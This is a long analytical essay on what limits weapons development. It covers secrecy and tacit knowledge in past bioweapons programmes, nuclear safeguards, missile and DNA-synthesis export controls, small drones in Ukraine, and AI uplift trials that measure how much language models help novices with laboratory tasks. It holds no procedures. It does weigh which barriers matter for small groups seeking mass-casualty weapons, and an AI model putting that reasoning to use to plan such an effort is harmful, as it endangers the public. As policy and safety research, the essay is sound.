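Secrecy discourages testing, and it can also slow a programme long before there is anything to test, because people who must hide their work find it hard to learn from one another. Most of the evidence comes from biological weapons, which use living organisms or their toxins to cause illness. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has banned these weapons since 1975, so any programme in a member state has had to be secret.

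*Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) makes the fullest case that organisation and management largely decide how biological weapons programmes turn out. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expanded the article into a book two years later. The publisher's summary of the book describes bioweapons development as slow, difficult and expensive, and says it rarely achieves what its sponsors expect, however much they spend.

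### Local skill and stable teams

She argues that living organisms change over time and respond to their surroundings, so the same procedure can give different results in two laboratories. Workers have to learn by trial and error what works in their own laboratory, and much of what they learn is never written down. In her chapter of *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, she points out that scientists in ordinary biology also often cannot reproduce a published experiment, even with the right training and equipment.

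A published paper can also hide how much work went into it. One influenza study that alarmed biosecurity officials in 2011 filled only eight journal pages, but according to Philip Egert, a large team had spent ten years preparing the experiment and four more carrying it out. His account appears in Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of scholarly reviews of the book with a reply from its author.

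This kind of skill passes slowly even between colleagues. When the Soviet authorities told one institute to produce a weapon that another had designed, its scientists, though experienced, could not do it at first. Even with training from the original designers, the work took five years. The Soviet bomb programme had faced a similar problem without access to the original designers.

A weapons project also needs several kinds of specialist, each of whom knows only part of the work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore gives a central role to managers, who have to keep teams together long enough to learn and let people in one team find out what another has discovered. In her framework, the internal influences on a programme are the organisation of the work, the style of management and the social setting. External influences include foreign help, the ability to absorb that help, political priority,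 economic conditions and location.

Between 2008 and 2012 she interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan and compared their accounts with newly declassified archives. The interviews cover the two largest programmes, so her accounts of the three smaller ones rest more on published records. Former staff of a disappointing project may prefer to blame its managers, so the archives are an important check on their accounts. The reviewers in the roundtable praised her evidence even where they disputed her conclusions.

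### Five programmes compared

The table uses Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's estimates of programme length and cost. The yearly averages are total cost divided by length, and none of the figures are adjusted for inflation or price differences between countries.

| Programme | Length | Cost | Average per year | Organisation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 years, ending in 1969 | $700 million | $26 million | Legal at the time, fairly open inside, low priority | Working weapons that did not satisfy the military |
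| Soviet Union | About 60 years, ending in the early 1990s | $35 billion | $580 million | Huge, fragmented and hidden | Working weapons, but little return on the last 20 years |
| Iraq | About 20 years, ending in 1996 | $80 million in the last five years | $16 million in those years | Hidden, run by a small circle around the ruler | Weapons that would probably have worked badly |
| South Africa | 12 years | $30 million | $2.5 million | Hidden, with an unsupervised director | Poisons for assassination |
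| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years, ending in 1995 | $10 million | $1.7 million | Hidden, run by a religious leader | No working weapon |

The American programme was the only one of the five that did not have to hide its existence from other governments' inspectors or its own police. *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development* (Nolan, 2016), a review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, describes routine contact among the programme's scientists and with outside academics. This openness was not enough, but the programme also had no unified management, went through several reorganisations and rarely mattered much to political leaders. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that it lacked anyone like Leslie Groves, the general who kept money and political support flowing to the wartime atomic bomb project. Former staff told her it took them about 20 years to learn to work with their chosen organisms.

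The Soviet programme was much larger. In *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025), a review of the Soviet and Iraqi cases, Amy Smithson puts its workforce at about 65,000 people in 40 to 50 facilities, many of them disguised as civilian industry. Smithson, an independent consultant, visited 16 of the facilities and interviewed more than 100 of the scientists. The secret police watched the staff constantly. Some scientists falsified results to protect themselves or their projects, and others followed orders they knew would lead to failure.

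According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the Soviet programme had achieved about as much as the American one by the 1960s, despite starting 20 years earlier. The comparison is useful because it does not depend on uncertain cost estimates. But it covers only the period before the Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme in the 1970s, by which time the United States had closed its own.

At first, Iraq recruited top graduates and rewarded them with foreign study. By the mid-1980s, Smithson reports, loyalty to the ruling party counted for more than grades or technical skill. She estimates that about 500 people worked on the programme, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book gives about 100. The figures may differ because Smithson includes people who worked on delivery. Political leaders made many of the technical decisions themselves. Iraq filled bombs and missile warheads shortly before the 1991 Gulf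 War, but both authors judge that these would have been largely ineffective.

South Africa's programme had nearly the opposite problem. Its director, Wouter Basson, had almost complete freedom from political and military control, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says he used this freedom to enrich himself. His case is evidence against the idea that scientists do good work if their superiors leave them alone.

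Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group that believed an apocalypse was coming. It had money, members trained in biology, and a legal status that discouraged the police from investigating. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that it failed at every stage of developing a biological weapon. She blames a lack of expertise, a leader who overruled his scientists, and the demands of secrecy. When the group moved its work to another site for security reasons, it lost skills that its members had acquired at the first site.

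The programme lengths in the table make some of these failures look worse than they were. Iraq's early efforts had faded by the late 1970s and restarted only in 1983, so its main programme ran for about eight years before a war interrupted it, and Aum's ran for six. If the Americans needed about 20 years to develop their expertise with far more money, neither Iraq nor Aum had enough time to show what better management would have achieved.

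### The price of hiding

The basic way to keep a large project secret is to divide it so that each person knows as little as possible. Smithson describes four levels of access in the Soviet programme. New recruits believed they were doing ordinary research. At the second level, officials told them the work was purely defensive. They learned its real purpose only at the third level, and heard about particular weapons and some of the links between them only at the fourth. Managers told newcomers not to talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories, which the newcomers found odd because such talk is a normal part of science. Few people knew everything their own institute was doing.

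Suppose a project has 20 people. If they can all talk to one another, 190 pairs can exchange ideas (20 × 19 ÷ 2). If managers split them into four sealed teams of five, only 40 pairs can. A defector can then expose four colleagues instead of 19, but anyone with a problem also has only four colleagues to ask for help. This hinders unpredictable work most, because managers cannot know in advance who will need to talk to whom.

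Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best evidence for this trade-off comes from changes within individual countries. According to Nolan, Soviet success rates improved measurably the few times the government let scientists communicate more openly. The American programme also struggled in its early years, when it classified too much, and did better later. These comparisons rule out many differences between countries, but factors other than secrecy could still have changed. The Soviet government relaxed its rules when it badly wanted a particular result, so those projects may also have received more money and attention.

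Soviet and Iraqi scientists also lived under governments that imprisoned and killed people for disloyalty, and they would have been afraid to report bad news even if their programmes had not been secret. The five cases therefore cannot show how much of the damage came from secrecy and how much from dictatorship.

The secrecy that caused this inefficiency did hide much of the Soviet programme. American intelligence agencies suspected that it existed and had identified some of its sites, but the first high-level scientist to defect did so only in 1989. His account overturned a belief in London and Washington that states with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones. The Soviet Union could keep the programme secret because it controlled the press, foreign travel and entire closed cities.

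Foreign intelligence agencies first underestimated Iraq's biological weapons programme and later overestimated it. During the 1991 war, American and allied aircraft did not bomb its main production site, which their intelligence had not identified, but destroyed an infant milk factory that had no part in the programme. United Nations inspectors gathered enough evidence to make Iraq admit in 1995 that it had produced biological agents. In 2002, American intelligence agencies declared with "high confidence" that Iraq had an active programme larger than the one before 1991, but investigators found no active programme after the 2003 invasion.

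Kathleen Vogel, a biochemist who turned to studying how governments assess such threats, attributes errors of this kind to the analysts' habits. According to New Books Network's summary of her 2012 book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, American analysts used a "biotech revolution" frame, concentrating on new technology and how widely it was spreading. She proposes a "biosocial" frame, in which analysts also consider who would use the technology, in what organisation and with what experience.

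One of Vogel's cases is the defector code-named Curveball, whose story about mobile weapons laboratories helped to justify the invasion of Iraq. Patel (2013), reporting a talk by Vogel, writes that technical analysts found his account so convincing that they did not look for confirmation. Analysts without technical training, who worked separately, could have told them that he was a taxi driver. Like the weapons programmes, the agencies watching for them had divided their work, and their results suffered. Better organisation alone might not have prevented the mistake, since Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also sees political motives behind the willingness to believe him.

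Critics of the BWC often overlook that, because of this trade-off, the treaty hinders violators even without inspections. Violators have to hide their programmes, and secrecy makes the programmes less effective. Egert and the historian Alex Spelling both found this argument persuasive. The Soviet case limits it, because the largest known programme expanded after the Soviet government had signed the treaty.

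In the roundtable, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery raised the possibility that, if secrecy and poor management do so much damage to biological weapons programmes, governments might simply let their enemies waste money on them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that intelligence agencies have too poor a record to be trusted to recognise a hopeless effort, and that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another." The strength of the barrier she describes therefore depends on the organisation trying to develop the weapons.

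### What five cases can support

Jacques Hymans, who studies nuclear programmes, asked in the roundtable what would count as success. For nuclear weapons, scholars can use the date of the first test. The book has no equally clear marker, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley conceded that she should not have left her definition in a footnote. She counts a weapon as working only if it can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that standard, the US and Soviet programmes succeeded and the other three failed.

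Such a demanding standard can hide dangerous results. In 1979 an accident at a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax and killed dozens of people. Hymans argues that it could have killed far more. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes the release as an accident involving an unfinished product, not a weapon. Both descriptions are fair, but a programme that can kill a city's residents by mistake already threatens other people. South Africa's programme also looks different by another standard. Hymans points out that it had the task of supplying poisons for assassinations, and that death squads used them extensively.

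The scale of the Soviet programme's achievements is harder to explain with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's theory. She says the programme's structure was the opposite of what efficient use of knowledge requires, yet it produced working weapons and made scientific discoveries. Hymans suggests that its size and fragmentation may have helped, because they let scientists avoid interference from Moscow, while those in Iraq's small programme could not escape Saddam Hussein's circle. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that Soviet scientists were far from autonomous. She attributes the successes to a few institute directors and politicians who found ways around the system, and says fragmentation kept those successes from spreading.

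The two also measure different things. She compares results with resources, and by that measure the Soviet programme was extremely wasteful, but a country under threat cares about the results themselves. The Soviet Union could afford many failures, even though money could not make its programme efficient.

Sources disagree about what the Soviet programme achieved. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that its effort to create new, genetically engineered weapons, its main aim after the early 1970s, never got beyond exploration. Smithson reports that some engineered agents did become weapons and that the economic collapse of 1991 stopped work on the most novel ones. Much of her account comes from Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected in 1992. American officials thought he exaggerated how much the programme produced, although visitors to its factories were later astonished by their capacity. If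 Smithson is right, the programme ended partly because its money ran out, and bad organisation explains less of the disappointing outcome. Montgomery concludes that a programme so badly run is a poor test of whether genetic engineering could produce new weapons under better management.

The framework has about eight influences, which also affect one another, but only five programmes to test them on, so several combinations of influences could explain the same outcomes. Montgomery asked for a table scoring each programme on each influence. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought this a good suggestion but feared that a table would oversimplify how the influences interact. It may, but without such scores it is hard to say what evidence would prove the theory wrong.

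The five are not a random sample either. The introduction to the collection by Bertherat and colleagues cites a study of 44 countries suspected of seeking biological weapons since 1915, which found that 23 had, or probably had, a programme at some point. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley examines four of them. Outsiders know most about programmes that ended, suffered defections or faced inspectors, so a well-run programme that kept its secrets would be missing from the record. It is unclear which way this biases the sample, because Soviet and South African secrets emerged during political upheavals that had little to do with the quality of the research.

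Agreement among scholars is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely on many of the same histories. Gregory Koblentz told the book website Rorotoko that his *Living Weapons* uses the American, Soviet, Russian, South African and Iraqi programmes and also looks at Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda. The five programmes Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied had all ended by the mid-1990s. Smithson notes that the US government concluded in 2025 that Russia was "extensively modernizing" sites from the Soviet programme, but little public information exists about how any current programme manages its staff.

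### Is biology losing its need for skill?

The age of the cases matters because laboratories have changed. Companies now sell kits with standard materials and instructions, and some carry out entire laboratory tasks for customers. Researchers call the expected result "de-skilling", meaning that people need less training because machines, kits or services do the difficult part.

Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, describe de-skilling as part of a dominant story among policymakers, in which engineers make biology easier, more people gain access to it and the danger of misuse rises. They call several of the story's assumptions myths. *Overstatements and Understatements in the Debate on Synthetic Biology, Bioterrorism and Ethics*, a 2021 paper, summarises their objection that although standard parts and machines have reduced the need for highly trained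 people, a weapons project would still require advanced skills, long practice and considerable infrastructure.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar case from everyday laboratory work. When a kit fails, scientists usually ask experts inside and outside their institution for help. New technology removes some problems but creates others, and users need enough knowledge to notice when something goes wrong. She has the same doubts about AI, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that general-purpose systems can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge.

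PCR machines, which copy DNA and replaced a technician's skill at that one task, support the other side. Both sides can be right, because such products remove the need for skill in single steps but not in a whole project. If so, programmes from before 1996 are an uncertain guide to how many difficult steps remain. Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, noted that a powerful new method of gene editing appeared as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was finishing her book. Eden asked exactly when tacit knowledge would still matter with such tools, which is a better question than whether it matters at all.

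A task can require tacit knowledge and still be easy. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a paper on the debate over synthetic biology, mentions an argument by the sociologist Harry Collins that people need such knowledge even to use a bread machine with a manual, yet many people make good bread with one. The difficulty of misuse depends on how long the skill takes to acquire and how often beginners fail without it. Trials in which people attempt harmless laboratory tasks, some with help from AI, can measure this more directly than historical evidence can.

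A group that pays a company to do a task no longer needs the skill, but it loses some secrecy because the company sees part of its work. Using a kit involves less contact with outsiders until the kit fails, when the group would normally ask someone for help. The Soviet programme employed thousands of specialists and kept them apart, whereas most of the people who could help a small group are outside it.

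### Small groups

Secrecy should therefore affect small groups differently from states. Five people in one room can tell each other everything, so they don't need to divide their work as the Soviet Union did. But they have fewer kinds of expertise, and each new recruit or adviser might report them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes in her article that organisation and management limited small programmes in much the same way as large ones, but her evidence for groups outside government comes mainly from one case.

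In her reply to the reviewers, she says that Aum's organisation, resources and stable surroundings made it more like a state than like most terrorist groups. A group that is poor, on the run or caught in a war should find the work even harder. But Aum's leader overruled his scientists, and a better-led group might achieve more with less money. We cannot tell from this one failure which difficulties every small group would face and which were specific to Aum.

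Al-Qaeda considered biological weapons but never set up a working laboratory, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. Its experience is weak evidence of how hard such weapons are to make, since the group gave up or lost its chance before it had seriously tried. One of its leaders, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote in 1999 that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that officials who exaggerate the ease of making such weapons may encourage people to seek them.

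In 1984, members of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh's religious commune in Oregon successfully carried out a salmonella attack. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley leaves it out of her study because it was a crude, local contamination and not a weapon by her definition. The exclusion is consistent, but it means her conclusion about small groups applies only to weapons capable of mass casualties. Limited attacks like this one need far less organisation.

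States can survive bad management more easily than small groups can. The Soviet Union could replace wasted money and staff for decades, while a small group may have only one chance to assemble the right people. Egert thinks terrorist organisations will usually prefer methods they already know will work over years of uncertain research. Aum remained dangerous despite its failure with biology, and in 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon instead.

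## Materials, production and logistics

A well-run group that kept its secrets would still need physical things. Unlike a file, which can be copied a million times at almost no cost, a kilogram of metal exists in only one place. Somebody has to make it, move it, store it and replace it once it is used. Governments can therefore count materials, license their sale and ask where a missing batch has gone.

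### Safeguards on fissile material

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, such as highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Producing it takes an industrial effort, and no group smaller than a state is known to have managed it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks nuclear material through safeguards, which Madden defines in *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* as technical measures to verify that nobody diverts material from peaceful activities to weapons. States declare what material they have, and inspectors check those declarations. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites.

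Nuclear safeguards are meant to detect a diversion of material early enough for other governments to respond. Kemp found that most states could now build a basic centrifuge without help, so this warning probably matters more than keeping the technology from them. The safeguards' record is hard to judge because many capable countries have not wanted a weapon.

Safeguards depend on access, which Iran has largely refused. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement to the IAEA's board in June, inspectors could do no field work there except at one power station. The agency therefore drew no conclusion for 2025 about previously declared material that inspectors could not verify, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The dispute was still open in September, when the United States, Britain, France and Germany introduced a draft resolution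 on it, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The IAEA did reach a conclusion for Ukraine during a war, and the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna welcomed that conclusion in a statement to the same board. Even in Iran, earlier inspections gave the agency a figure for the material it has to find, whereas nobody could produce such a figure for copies of a document.

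### Missile exports

The 35 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) voluntarily limit exports of missiles and drones that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Under the regime's rules, members should nearly always refuse to export complete systems able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). A second category covers equipment, software and technology that could help a buyer build such systems (Arms Control Association, *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*).

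Before the Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987, the Soviet Union supplied its clients with finished Scuds. Gormley credits export refusals and diplomacy during the regime's first decade with helping to thwart missile programmes in nine places, among them Argentina, Egypt, Libya and South Africa. The nine also include South Korea and Taiwan, which later developed cruise missiles, and Iraq, where war and sanctions did much to thwart the programme. The regime's clearest effect has therefore been delay, which is difficult to separate from the effects of other pressures.

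In September 2025 the United States announced that it would review exports of large drones as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft, which removes the presumption of refusal. An American official told Reuters that the change would keep Turkey and China from taking the market. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls for more radical reform, arguing that selling better missiles and drones to chosen partners now helps American security. Others want to keep the existing standards, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes as "widely regarded as effective". The dispute is mainly about which governments may buy large aircraft, so its outcome will have little effect on the small drones that made cheap perception a concern.

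### Orders for synthetic DNA

Anyone can copy the text of a genetic sequence, but a laboratory needs the molecule itself, synthetic DNA, which companies make to order. Screening means a company checks the requested sequence and the customer before it fills the order. The purpose, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a US health department page, is to keep people without a legitimate reason from obtaining sequences that would be dangerous if misused.

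*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces American policy on screening from voluntary guidance in 2010, through a revision in 2023, to a rule that tied screening to federal research money. Under ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, scientists with federal funding for work in the life sciences had to buy from suppliers that met its requirements. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later it was unclear whether they had done so, according to a letter from Senator Ossoff's office (June 2026). A Congressional Research Service report, as summarised by Legis1, found no replacement at the time of writing, though the industry has its own standards.

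Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would set a firmer rule, requiring companies to screen both orders and customers (Bergeson & Campbell, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). In June, researchers, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter (GEN, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). It is difficult to say how much harm screening has prevented, because there is no record of people who decided not to place an order.

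### Dual-use trade

Many inputs to weapons are dual-use, meaning they also have civilian uses. Montiel (2025), in *Intangible Threats*, argues that dual-use technology, AI and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) have made existing missile controls "ineffective", and that governments must now control expertise as well as objects. His conclusion is stronger than his argument supports, because he also writes that the engineering of reliable long-range missiles remains closely guarded and technically demanding, which would be surprising if the controls achieved nothing.

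In June 2026, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, traced the weakness to politics. The United States and China increasingly use export controls as bargaining tools in their trade disputes, which erodes the trust that joint controls need. Russia has vetoed additions to the shared lists of controlled items. SIPRI still finds that the export control regimes have a unique role, since proposals to replace them have gained little support. Discussions in one regime led to national and EU controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing, even though its members could not agree on a common list. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter of SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, adds that the regimes slightly updated their lists during 2025 and that nobody made a serious effort to dismantle them.

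Montiel's argument is most convincing for commodity components such as perception modules, because they are also used in consumer products such as doorbells, which no government can regulate as missile parts. Export controls work better when a weapon needs something with few civilian buyers, as nuclear weapons do. For a small drone, most of the remaining difficulty is in production and support.

### Two arguments for slow change

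Gilli and Gilli (2016) argued in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* that these demands would make drone warfare spread slowly, even in a globalised economy where hardware and components travel easily. In their theory, designing and manufacturing an advanced system takes laboratories, test sites, factories and experience that a firm cannot easily borrow from another field. To use the system, an armed force also needs trained people, suitable procedures and infrastructure such as communications networks and command centres. In their summary for The Diplomat, they compare counting a country's drones to counting its trains without looking at its railway network.

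A government that buys finished drones does not have to develop them, but it still has to learn to use them well. France funded several programmes from the late 1990s to imitate American and Israeli surveillance drones, then gave up in 2013 and decided to buy American ones. Iraq obtained armed drones, but its first strike with them killed some of its own soldiers.

Gilli and Gilli tested the theory on surveillance drones, unmanned combat aircraft and loitering munitions, which circle an area before they attack. They found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them. They predicted that only the wealthiest and most advanced countries would field drones able to change the global balance of military power.

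Calcara, Gilli and colleagues extended the argument in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022). The team includes both Gillis, so the two works are not independent evidence. The article describes air warfare since the 1960s as a contest between hiding and finding. Modern forces can usually hit what they can see, so aircraft and air defences both survive by staying hidden while they search for each other. Drones are part of this contest and have not ended it.

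Calcara and his co-authors conclude that drones don't give attackers a general advantage, because jamming and air defences can stop them. They also conclude that drones don't make weak armed forces equal to strong ones, because drones rely on expensive supporting equipment and skilled people, and that drones don't end close combat, because soldiers on the ground can still hide. They found support for all three conclusions in the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, but they looked only at large drones, which weigh more than 600 kilograms at take-off.

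### Output and organisation in Ukraine

Ukraine's production of small drones contradicts the first part of the 2016 theory. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, Molloy (2026) reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million small piloted attack drones a year alone, not counting other kinds. The armed forces used more than 200,000 drones a month on average that year. Manufacturers could grow this fast because they did borrow from another field. These aircraft began as racing toys, and many small workshops could assemble them from parts that hobbyists already bought.

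Evidence from the same war supports the second part of the theory. Ukraine's army had no formal specialisation for drone operators, so it created several, along with a separate branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), based on field research for the British think tank RUSI, describes "massive efforts" to train pilots and install the infrastructure that lets commanders keep control at the front.

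Organisation also seems to affect results strongly. *Armies need their own drone air force flown by specialist soldiers* (Business Insider, 2024) reports that RUSI researchers saw Ukrainian military data in which the efficiency of drone operations rose from 10% to as much as 70% for some kinds of mission when a dedicated formation carried them out. Makers and users of AI guidance modules claim about the same improvement from the modules. The two measures may not be comparable, and dedicated units may get better equipment and easier missions. But if the data are roughly right, an army can gain as much from reorganising its crews as from buying the modules.

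### What happened to one team's flights

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served on a Ukrainian attack drone team for six months in 2024 and 2025 and kept records of its flights. He published them in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025). The records cover only one team in one heavily contested area, but they come from someone who isn't selling a product.

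| Outcome | Share of flights |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and detonated | 43% |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
| Hit the target but did not detonate | about 10% |
| Lost to the team's own side's jamming | about 3% |
| Lost to interference from other drones | at least 3% |
| Other failures | about 10% |

The last row is the remainder, assuming none of the categories overlap. As a rough estimate from the records, the success rate would have risen from 43% to 74% if a perfect guidance module had saved every flight lost to enemy jamming and each of those flights had then succeeded. That is close to what the makers of guidance modules claim.

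But the team also had to turn down many missions because of weather, technical problems or jamming. When Jajcay counts these as failures, the success rate falls to between 20% and 30% of the missions commanders requested, which implies that the team turned down roughly 30% to 53% of requests. With the perfect module, it would have succeeded in about 34% to 52% of all requests, or somewhat more if the module also made it possible to fly missions turned down because of jamming. Even then, around half of requests or more would not have led to a successful strike, because better guidance would not have prevented cancellations for weather or technical problems.

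Faults kept about a quarter of the drones from taking off, and crews used many of these for spare parts. Skilled pilots were also scarce. The basic pilots' course took about five weeks, and Jajcay thought its graduates still needed experience at the front. Becoming highly proficient could take months, though terminal guidance now reduces the need for this skill.

Jajcay was disillusioned by his team's results. Most of its missions were against targets that another weapon had already hit, and fewer than one in ten achieved a precise strike that only this kind of drone could have made. The effect of drones appears much larger in official totals. Osborne's *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes* reports that Ukrainian defence officials credit drones of all kinds with striking more than 800,000 targets in 2025, or 80% of all targets struck.

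Both accounts can be true, because a weapon that usually fails can still dominate a battlefield if an industry keeps replacing it. At 200,000 drones a month, success rates between 20% and 43% would produce roughly 480,000 to a million hits a year. This calculation cannot confirm the official figure, because it applies one team's results to a whole army and some hits would be repeat strikes.

### Learning from the front

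Constant use also improves the equipment, because manufacturers learn from front-line crews. Molloy found that both armies were adapting in cycles of weeks, while peacetime forces take months or years.

A setback in 2024 shows what happens without close contact between makers and users. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports that Ukraine first used AI-guided drones on a large scale that March, but interest had fallen sharply by June. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs a company that makes guidance systems, says another firm had begun selling cheap kits without training. He says the kits performed badly, partly because users didn't understand them, and units stopped wanting the technology. Sakharchuk had a reason to blame a competitor's products, but his account fits the fact that the same general technology later spread widely once makers and users worked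 closely together.

The episode is this war's most direct evidence of what a buyer gets from a module alone. The kits were cheap, widely available and aimed at people who already flew drones in combat, but they still disappointed. Newer modules are better integrated and tested, so the same mistake may be less likely now.

### Large drones and small ones

The predictions of 2016 and 2022 were much more accurate for large drones than for small ones. The last column of the table includes one-way drones, which fly long distances and destroy themselves on their targets.

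| Prediction | Large drones | Small and one-way drones |
|---|---|---|
| Few countries can make effective ones | Partly held | Failed |
| Using them well takes organisation and infrastructure | Held | Held, but Ukraine built both within a few years |
| Jamming and air defences can stop them | Held | Held for most single drones, but not for their combined effect |
| They do not make weak forces equal to strong ones | Held in the three wars studied | Held, though they helped the weaker side considerably |
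| Close combat continues | Held | Held so far |

Even for large drones, the first prediction was too pessimistic about some countries. In 2016 Gilli and Gilli noted that Turkey had not managed to build its own version of a 20-year-old American drone. By 2025 the United States was loosening its export rules partly to compete with Turkish manufacturers. The prediction about defences was more accurate. Ukraine's large Turkish drones drew wide attention in the first weeks of the invasion but mattered much less once Russia had organised its air defences.

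Individual long-range one-way drones are just as vulnerable. Only about 10% reach well-defended targets, according to RUSI research reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Yet Plichta's *Precise mass in action*, a peer-reviewed study of Ukraine's campaign up to January 2025, found that such drones severely harmed Russia. Sceptics correctly predicted that defences would shoot down most drones, but they underestimated what an attacker can achieve by accepting those losses. Russia launched about 55,000 one-way drones in 2025, five times as many as the year before, according to British defence officials cited in Ukrinform's *In 2025, Russia launches five times more kamikaze drones against Ukraine*.

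Drones have helped Ukraine compensate for shortages of soldiers and other weapons, which is one of the things sceptics doubted they could do. Watling's account also supports the sceptics' caution, because Russia copied Ukraine's methods, which reduced the advantage, and began to search for and attack drone crews. Russian infantry still infiltrates Ukrainian positions on foot, partly because Ukraine has too few soldiers to hold the line. Justin Bronk of RUSI told Forces News that drones are "not a replacement" for advanced weapons but increasingly help those weapons get through.

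### A state at war and a small group

Nearly everything that made small drones effective in Ukraine came from a state fighting for its survival. The government could buy from hundreds of companies, train pilots openly, replace thousands of lost aircraft every day and rely on allies for money. A clandestine group has none of these advantages and has to train in secret.

The difference in experience may matter most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden fault affects one flight in 20. A unit that flies 200 times a month will see it about ten times a month and can start looking for the cause. A group that makes ten trial flights has a 60% chance of never seeing it (0.95¹⁰). The unit also keeps its knowledge if it loses a pilot, because other crews have learned the same lessons.

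In other respects the group's task is smaller, because it doesn't have to supply a front line, keep a success rate high for months or defeat an army that is adapting to it. Ukraine built much of its organisation for those purposes, so the organisation's size is a poor guide to what a single attack would require. Jajcay's success rate doesn't apply to a single attack either, because it reflects intense jamming, winter weather and targets that were trying to survive.

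Gilli and Gilli asked whether drones would change the balance of power between countries, but a non-state group can kill people without changing that balance. They briefly considered such groups and thought drones were less cost-effective for them than the weapons they already had. They made that judgement in 2016, before a war had turned small attack drones into a mass-produced weapon, and it concerns what a group would prefer to use rather than what it could do.

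## What uplift trials have found

Uplift trials can measure how much today's AI helps, which the history of weapons programmes cannot. They use proxy tasks, which are harmless but require similar skills to dangerous ones. In the most reliable trials, organisers randomly assign people to work with or without AI. This makes the two groups alike on average, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the AI.

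Early trials found that access to AI made little difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI study of 100 people who answered questions about making biological threats. Those who had GPT-4 as well as the internet did at most slightly better than those with the internet alone, and the difference was not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it. A similar exercise by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans. Both studies assessed only written work and used models that are long out of date.

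### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, models had begun to beat specialists on written tests of biology. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. Nobody knew how much models with such scores would help a beginner do laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help novices with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing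 human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that cannot multiply on its own, and measuring RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus were the core tasks, because together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Of the 153 participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the developers' filters against dangerous biology questions. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods, equipment and materials to use. They could repeat a task as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions. They could read online forums but not ask questions there. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

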